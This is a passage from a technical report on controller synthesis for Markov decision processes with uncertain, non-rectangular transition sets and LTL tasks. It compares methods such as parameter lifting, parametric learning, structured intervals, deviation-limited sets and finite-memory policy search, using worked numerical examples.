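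Grand-Clément proves that this problem arises for every non-rectangular convex set under some rewards. With at least two states and two actions, a compact convex set is state rectangular if and only if a uniformly optimal policy exists for every reward function and every discount factor below 1. If the policy must also be deterministic, the set's convex hull must be state-action rectangular, and this result also holds for compact sets that are not convex.

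The requirement "for every reward function" is stronger than someone with one LTL task needs. The proofs use rewards chosen to suit the set, and these may depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. For a particular task, one model may be worst everywhere, as with the heaviest parcel. Robust value iteration is then exact even though the original set is not rectangular. Some structured non-rectangular sets also remain tractable for a restricted class of rewards.

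### What the hardness results leave open

NP-hardness describes how the running time grows on the worst instances, so a given problem may still be quick to solve. With 20 landings there are 2²⁰ lists of doors, just over a million, which a computer can check almost instantly. The hard instances also need a threshold exactly at the boundary between "yes" and "no" cases. In practice, the required probability may be below the worst result of the computed policy or above the smallest single-model optimum, and then the four-number test settles the question without an exact algorithm. In the chain for 2, 3, 6, the test may leave a wide range open, since the rectangular value is 0 and each single-model optimum is 35/36.

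The exact problem may also be harder than any problem in NP. The reduction for two models uses no cycles, so it gives only a lower bound on the difficulty for systems that can revisit their states, where an optimal policy may need infinite memory.

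## Keeping part of the dependence at a bearable cost

Even when the exact problem is too hard, the user can still keep some of the links between the models. Some methods keep a shared parameter fixed while verifying a policy, some preserve structure inside each row, and others keep the complete list of models but limit the policy's memory. These methods reduce different losses, so one that works well against widening may do nothing about mixing or switching.

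### Splitting the range of a shared parameter

Models often differ only in a few numbers, such as a parcel's weight or a radio channel's reliability. A *parametric MDP* writes its transition probabilities as formulas in these numbers. *Parameter lifting* bounds the success probability of one fixed policy over a whole range of parameter values:

1. Build the Markov chain that the policy produces on the product.
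2. Give each state of the chain its own copy of every parameter, which may take any value in the range. The uncertainty is now rectangular, so robust value iteration yields a lower bound.
3. If the bound meets the requirement, stop. Otherwise, evaluate the chain at a few parameter values. If one of them violates the requirement, the policy fails.
4. If neither happens, split the range and repeat the procedure on each part.

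For the relaxation in step 2, Schnitzer and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on parameter synthesis by Quatmann, Dehnert and colleagues, and *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025) by Heck, Quatmann and colleagues.

Nature can still mix and switch within one part of the range, but it can't combine values from different parts. Take the coin that must show heads and then tails, with a fixed probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. The true guarantee is 0.24, and the bound approaches it as the parts shrink:

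| Number of equal parts | Width of each part | Lowest bound over the parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.025 | 0.23 |

Only the parts with loose bounds need further splitting. For example, splitting the two outer quarters again, which gives six parts in total, is enough to certify a probability of 0.225. Splitting can never certify a requirement of exactly 0.24, because the part that contains 0.4 always has a bound slightly below 0.24.

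One split can sometimes remove the whole switching loss. For the coin whose probability of heads can be anything from 0 to 1, the rectangular guarantee that two successive tosses eventually agree was 0. Splitting the range at 1/2 raises this guarantee to 1. In the lower half, every toss shows tails with probability at least 1/2, so two tails in a row eventually occur with probability 1. The same holds for heads in the upper half.

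The policy must stay the same in all parts. Optimizing it separately in each part would give the controller information it doesn't have. In the two-door example, this would raise the apparent guarantee from 0.91 to 0.99.

The number of parameters limits the method. Halving the width of the parts in every direction doubles their number with one parameter but multiplies it by 64 with six. When the formulas are linear in each parameter, the worst-case parameter values for a row lie at a corner of the part, but with six parameters each part has 64 corners. Schnitzer and colleagues saw the same effect in a related method that lists the corners of a parameter region. It was fast on a betting game with two parameters but became ineffective in higher dimensions.

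### Estimating the shared parameters

If the range of a parameter is unknown, it has to be estimated from data. Schnitzer and colleagues, whose aircraft and rover simulations appeared earlier, combine observations that would be kept apart if separate intervals were used.

Some of this combining is simple. Transitions with the same formula have the same true probability, so the analyst can pool their observations, which is called *parameter tying*. The smallest aircraft model has 73,033 transitions but only 721 distinct formulas, so tying also divides the allowed error probability among far fewer intervals. Schnitzer and colleagues include this step even in their baseline.

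Their own method also combines bounds from different formulas that share a parameter. Suppose one transition has probability θ and another, elsewhere in the system, has probability 1 − θ. If the data show that each probability is between 0.4 and 0.7, then θ must be between 0.4 and 0.6, and neither probability can exceed 0.6. Separate intervals would allow both to be 0.7.

Linear programs can turn the set of consistent parameter values back into intervals for the solver. Solving two programs for each distinct formula gives its smallest and largest possible values. Another variant takes less computation by solving two programs for each parameter and computing the formulas from the resulting ranges, but it discards the relations between parameters. For example, if the data show only that θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, the formula (θ₁ + θ₂)/2 equals exactly 1/2, but the separate ranges of θ₁ and θ₂ would allow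 any value from 0 to 1.

The experiments show both the benefit and the risk. Each entry gives the worst and best value that the estimated set allows for the policy that is optimal in the true model, and the total running time:

| Benchmark | Pooled intervals only | Two programs per parameter | Two programs per formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover with 1.75 million states, success probability | 0 to 0.877 (2,169 s) | 0.044 to 0.922 (2,554 s) | 0.599 to 0.635 (2,306 s) |
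| Betting game, 50 rounds, expected money | 14.4 to 65.3 (2.7 s) | 25.8 to 28.7 (6.5 s) | 25.8 to 28.7 (7.5 s) |
| Customer engagement, 100 levels, expected cost | 38.4 to 49.3 (5.5 s) | 16.6 to 5,422 (4.4 s) | 39.8 to 45 (1.0 s) |
| Two parallel betting games, 20 rounds, expected money | 13 to 110 (21 s) | 25.4 to 31.7 (666 s) | More than 2 hours |

Using two programs per formula is usually the best choice, except on the last benchmark, which has 185,209 distinct formulas. On the rover, it takes only 6% longer than the baseline and raises the guarantee from 0 to 0.599. Most of these benchmarks measure expected rewards, so the evidence for temporal tasks comes only from the aircraft and the rover.

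The method also handles formulas that multiply parameters. It replaces each product z = xy with linear inequalities called *McCormick envelopes*, which allow all the true values and a few extra ones. If x and y both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the envelopes allow z to be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.26 at x = y = 0.5, where the true product is 0.25. Halving both ranges reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0025, so the method repeatedly tightens the ranges before it solves the model.

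Sometimes no parameter value fits all the intervals. If the formulas are correct, this happens with probability at most δ, where 1 − δ is the confidence level (0.999 in the experiments). It is therefore evidence that the formulas are wrong, which one could never detect by treating the intervals separately. Schnitzer and colleagues suggest falling back to the original intervals then. But intervals from pooled data rely on some of the same formulas, so a user who doubts them should estimate the intervals again without pooling.

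In a second experiment, the policy itself collected the data. Whenever the number of observations for some state-action pair doubled, the program updated the model and explored with the policy that looked best under the most favourable parameters. With the shared formulas, the program reached the same guarantee in up to ten times fewer runs.

For tasks such as G F depot, an estimated interval that starts at 0 causes the support problem described earlier. Schnitzer and colleagues note that if the user knows from the system's structure that the transition is possible, a sufficiently small positive number can replace the zero. The number must be below the true probability, or the guarantee no longer holds.

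All these sets use the dependence between rows to estimate the parameters but not to compute the policy. In that computation, θ may still differ between state-action pairs and between visits. If door a opens with probability θ and door b with probability 1 − θ, and θ lies between 0.1 and 0.9, the rectangular value for two attempts is 0.19 however carefully the analyst constructs the rows. More data can raise this value by narrowing the range. For example, if θ is known to be at least 0.8, trying door a twice succeeds with probability at least 0.96.

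### Tighter rows for continuous systems

When an MDP approximates a continuous system, the probabilities within a single row can depend on each other in useful ways. Suppose a robot moves on a plane with independent random disturbances in the horizontal and vertical directions. The probability of landing in a cell is then the product of a horizontal and a vertical probability. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2025), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, keep this product form by storing separate intervals for each direction.

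In an example based on their numbers, the robot ends up in the upper half of a region with probability 0.4 to 0.5, and in the left half with probability 0.6 to 0.8. Multiplying the bounds gives an ordinary interval for each quarter:

| Quarter | Interval | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0.24 to 0.40 | Fails |
| Upper right | 0.08 to 0.20 | Succeeds |
| Lower left | 0.30 to 0.48 | Succeeds |
| Lower right | 0.10 to 0.24 | Fails |

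The ordinary intervals guarantee a success probability of only 0.08 + 0.30 = 0.38. But if the two directions are independent, the success probability is at least 0.5. It equals 0.5 when the upper and lower halves are equally likely, whatever the horizontal probability.

Finding this exact minimum means minimizing a product of unknowns, for which Mathiesen and colleagues know no efficient exact method, so they solve for one direction at a time. Nature first minimizes the probability of the right side in the upper half, which is 0.2, and of the left side in the lower half, which is 0.6. It then gives each half probability 0.5, which gives a bound of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40. This bound is lower than 0.5 because nature may choose a different horizontal probability for each vertical outcome, but they prove that it is never lower than the bound from multiplied intervals.

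Treating each direction separately also saves memory. On a grid of 40 by 40 cells, an ordinary interval model stores up to 3,200 numbers for each state-action pair, while the structured one stores 160. For a system with seven dimensions and about two million states, Mathiesen and colleagues report needing 2.3 gigabytes instead of an estimated 70 terabytes. The average guaranteed probability of staying safe for 10 steps was 0.952, and the computation took just under four hours. However, this system and a similar one with six dimensions have no control inputs, so they test verification but not the choice of actions.

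On a building automation task with four inputs, the average guarantee was 0.263, compared with 0.090 and 0.174 for two methods based on ordinary intervals. On one robot task, however, the tool IMPaCT, which calculates the ordinary intervals more accurately, did slightly better (0.890 versus 0.889).

On a two-dimensional parking task with 2,500 cells, the average gap between the lower and upper bounds was 0.020 for the structured intervals and 0.265 for SySCoRe, a tool that uses ordinary MDP abstractions. But SySCoRe used much less memory per cell. With 360,000 cells, it reached a gap of 0.006 in 115 megabytes, while the structured intervals needed 938 megabytes for a gap of 0.007. Mathiesen and colleagues expect their method to have the advantage in higher dimensions, where adding cells quickly becomes computationally demanding, but SySCoRe could not run the higher-dimensional benchmarks.

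Gracia, Laurenti and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances*, study systems with known dynamics whose random disturbances are known only from samples. They specify tasks in LTL over finite traces, where a finite part of the run must satisfy the formula. They bound the probability of moving to each cell next, and also of moving to groups of cells. All these bounds are linear, so each row set is a polytope.

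To compute the bounds, the program calculates where the system could land from any point in the current cell under each sampled disturbance. The share of samples for which the system is certain to land in a target gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching it, and the share for which it might land there gives an upper bound. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin for sampling error.

Groups help because the possible landing area often covers several small cells. Suppose that in 90% of the samples this area lies entirely within cells where the task succeeds, and in the other 10% it touches the same four cells where the task fails. With a margin of 0.02, each failing cell may have probability up to 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12, so separate intervals allow a total failure probability of 0.48 and guarantee a success probability of only 0.52. Treating the successful cells as one group raises this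 guarantee to 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88.

Because of the sampling margin, even a cell that no sample reaches has an upper probability bound of 0.02, so 50 distant cells could together receive all the probability unless other bounds prevent it. To limit this, Gracia and colleagues use the samples to estimate a region that contains nearly all disturbances, and restrict the next state accordingly. By their formula, 688 samples are enough for the region to cover 99% of the disturbance probability with confidence 0.999. They report needing up to 1,000 times fewer samples than earlier methods and about a tenth of the computing time.

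Both methods reduce the widening loss but keep the rows rectangular. Rectangularity suits uncertainty about the robot's position within a cell, since that position may differ on every visit. It is more pessimistic than necessary for an unknown disturbance distribution, which is the same in every cell and throughout the run.

### Rows built from shared factors

An uncertainty set is *r-rectangular* if every row is a known mixture of r uncertain distributions, called factors, and each factor can vary independently of the others:

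$$P(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_{s,a}(i)\,w_i,\qquad w_i\in W_i.$$

The weights u are known and non-negative. For example, suppose a machine breaks down only under heavy load, with an unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Job a causes heavy load 20% of the time and job b 70% of the time. The breakdown probability is then 0.02 to 0.06 for job a and 0.07 to 0.21 for job b, and the two probabilities rise and fall together.

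The link does not change the worst case in this example, because 0.3 is the worst value for both jobs. According to Grand-Clément, this holds for all compact r-rectangular sets under discounted rewards that do not depend on the next state. The worst choice of each factor leads to the least valuable next states, and because the weights are non-negative, that choice is worst for every row that uses the factor. The rectangular answer is therefore exact. Grand-Clément suggests that working with rectangular sets directly may be easier.

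Shared factors cannot represent the two doors. If they could, choosing the more favourable version of every factor would make both doors open with probability at least 0.9, which neither model allows. The links that an r-rectangular set can express are therefore often the ones that cause no mixing loss.

An LTL task can change this. The following argument is this report's own derivation from the definitions, not a published theorem. It starts from a construction by Grand-Clément that splits every transition into two steps. The system first moves to an extra state for factor i with the known probability u(i), then draws the next system state from wᵢ. All the uncertainty is now in r rows, one for each factor.

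In the product, the extra state for factor i has one copy for each automaton state q. All copies must use the same wᵢ, but they may assign different values to the same next system state s′, because the automaton moves from q to its own successor q′. Nature's best choice of factor for q minimizes

$$\sum_{s'}w_i(s')\,V(s',q').$$

If the same wᵢ is best for every undecided automaton state, one fixed model contains all of nature's worst rows. The rectangular value is then exact if all versions of a factor have the same support. This holds for F depot, G ¬stairs and G F depot, for the same reasons they have no switching loss.

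For other tasks, treating the copies as independent allows switching again. In the coin machine, the toss is a single factor, but the task of showing heads and then tails creates two copies of it. Treating these copies as independent lowers the guarantee from 0.24 to 0.16.

Keeping the copies linked can be intractable even with a single factor and no actions. Grand-Clément proves this for rewards that depend on the next state, and his reduction carries over to LTL. The system draws two nodes of a network, one after the other, from the same unknown distribution. The task succeeds if the two nodes are the same or no link joins them. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the lowest success probability is 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest group of nodes that are all joined to each other. Finding ω is NP-hard. For a triangle, the guaranteed success probability is 1/3. It would fall to 0 if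 the distribution could change after the first draw, because the second node could then always be a neighbour of the first.

Shared factors also make learning useful. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a single unknown distribution determines every next state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy that depends only on the current state guarantees a total reward of −3.33. A policy that uses one early observation to guess the distribution guarantees about −2.66.

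### Limiting nature's deviations

Some disturbances are possible at any time but rare, such as a failed component or a sudden gust. *Lightning does not strike twice* sets start from a normal model P̂ and let nature deviate from it at most K times during a run. The solver adds the number j of past deviations to the state. For j < K, the value equation on the product is

$$V(s,q,j)=\max_a\min\Big\{\sum_{s'}\hat P(s,a,s')V(s',q',j),\ \min_{p\in U(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s',q',j+1)\Big\}.$$

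Once j reaches K, only the normal model remains. This creates K + 1 copies of the product. The automaton adds no difficulty because nature may switch anyway.

Suppose a single door normally opens with probability 0.9, and a deviation lowers this to 0.1. Over two attempts, the guaranteed probability that the door opens at least once is 0.99 with no deviations, 0.91 with at most one and 0.19 with two. A limit of one deviation therefore recovers most of the guarantee that would be lost with unlimited deviations, if the user can justify the limit. The limit doesn't describe a fixed but unknown model, in which the door may open with probability 0.1 on every attempt.

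A *k-rectangular* set generalizes this idea to tasks with a limited number of steps in which the system visits each state at most once. Once nature has chosen some rows, only certain combinations of the other rows remain possible. The uncertainty set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, these combinations can form at most k different sets. The solver adds the current set of combinations to the state, which multiplies the number of states by at most k. State rectangular sets have k = 1, and sets that allow at most K deviations have k = K + 1. For a list of ℓ models, the models still possible form a nonempty subset of the list, so k can be as large as 2^ℓ − 1.

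Both constructions assume that the policy sees which rows nature has chosen. As Grand-Clément points out, a real controller usually sees only the next state. This makes the computed value potentially too high, which is a more serious problem than pessimism. With three attempts at the two doors, the comparison is as follows:

| Assumption | Best guaranteed probability |
|---|---|
| Switching nature with independent rows | 0.271 |
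| One fixed model, never revealed | 0.955 |
| One fixed model, revealed after the first attempt | 0.991 |

The third line is the value a k-rectangular computation gives when each attempt has its own state. No controller that sees only whether the door opened can guarantee that value.

When the number of deviations is limited, one can correct this by fixing a policy that ignores the count j and computing nature's best response to it. Nature may still use j, so the problem becomes an ordinary MDP in which only nature makes choices. Its solution gives a valid guarantee for a controller that cannot observe deviations.

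### Searching for a small policy on the original list

When the uncertainty is a short list of complete models, limiting the policy's memory keeps every link between their rows. The user fixes the number of memory values and solves the quadratic value equations described earlier. Each model has its own equations, but all use the same policy. The solver maximizes a number t that must not exceed the success probability in any model.

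The problem is non-convex, so a fast solver may return a policy that isn't the best of its size. Evaluating that policy in each listed model, as in the four-number test, still gives a valid guarantee. The test's upper bound then limits how much a better policy could gain.

A little memory can be enough. In Raskin and Sankur's example of repeated testing, the optimal policy compares the number of direct returns with the number of detours and needs infinite memory. If the policy stops counting once the difference reaches a fixed limit, its guarantee is still close to the optimum:

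| Policy | Memory values | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1 | 0.500 |
| Remember the last return | 2 | 0.600 |
| Count differences up to 1 | 3 | 0.618 |
| Count differences up to 2 | 5 | 0.648 |
| Count differences up to 3 | 7 | 0.656 |
| Count without limit | Infinite | 0.658 |

Even without extra memory, a simple search that changes one choice at a time can get stuck. Suppose the staircase from the NP-hardness proof has the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6. A policy that tries door a at the landings with 2 and 4, and door b at the others, fails with probability 1/8 in model 1 and 1/18 in model 2. Changing the door at any one landing raises the larger of these probabilities. But changing the doors at the landings with 4 and 6 together makes both probabilities 1/12, which is below 1/8. Restarting the search from several policies, including the one from the rectangular computation, reduces the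 risk of missing such improvements.

The search can be combined with region splitting when a parameter may take infinitely many values. The user finds a policy for a short list of values, checks it over the whole range, adds the worst value found to the list and searches again. Suppose door a opens with probability θ, door b opens with probability 1 − θ, and θ lies between 0.1 and 0.9:

1. For θ = 0.9 alone, the best policy tries door a twice. The check finds that it guarantees only 0.19, at θ = 0.1.
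2. For 0.9 and 0.1 together, the best policy tries a and then b. Its success probability is 1 − θ(1 − θ), which is lowest at θ = 0.5, where it is 0.75.
3. At θ = 0.5, every policy succeeds with probability 0.75. No policy can guarantee more, so the search is finished.

The result is exact for the whole range, while the rectangular value is 0.19. In harder problems, the search may not find the best policy and the check gives only a lower bound, but the user can stop as soon as that bound meets the requirement.

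The table summarizes what each method needs, guarantees and costs:

| What is known | Method | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed policy and the ranges of a few shared parameters | Region splitting | Lower bound for that policy, which tightens as the parts shrink | Number of parts grows exponentially with the number of parameters |
| Formulas with shared parameters, and data | Parametric learning | Lower bound at a chosen confidence level; mixing and switching remain | Two linear programs per distinct formula |
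| Continuous dynamics with independent noise in each direction | Structured intervals | Lower bound at least as high as with multiplied intervals | A nested minimization for each row |
| Continuous dynamics, with disturbances known from samples | Polytopes with bounds on groups of cells | Lower bound for finite-trace LTL at a chosen confidence level | Samples, and more constraints per row |
| Rows that mix a few uncertain factors | r-rectangular set, solved as a rectangular one | Exact if each factor has one worst version for all automaton states, with equal supports; otherwise a lower bound | Same as for a rectangular set |
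| A limit K on deviations from a normal model | Deviation count added to the state | Exact if the policy sees the count; otherwise needs a separate check | K + 1 copies of the product |
| A short list of complete models | Search for a finite-memory policy | Exact worst case of the policy found, which may not be the best | Non-convex search, then one linear system per model |
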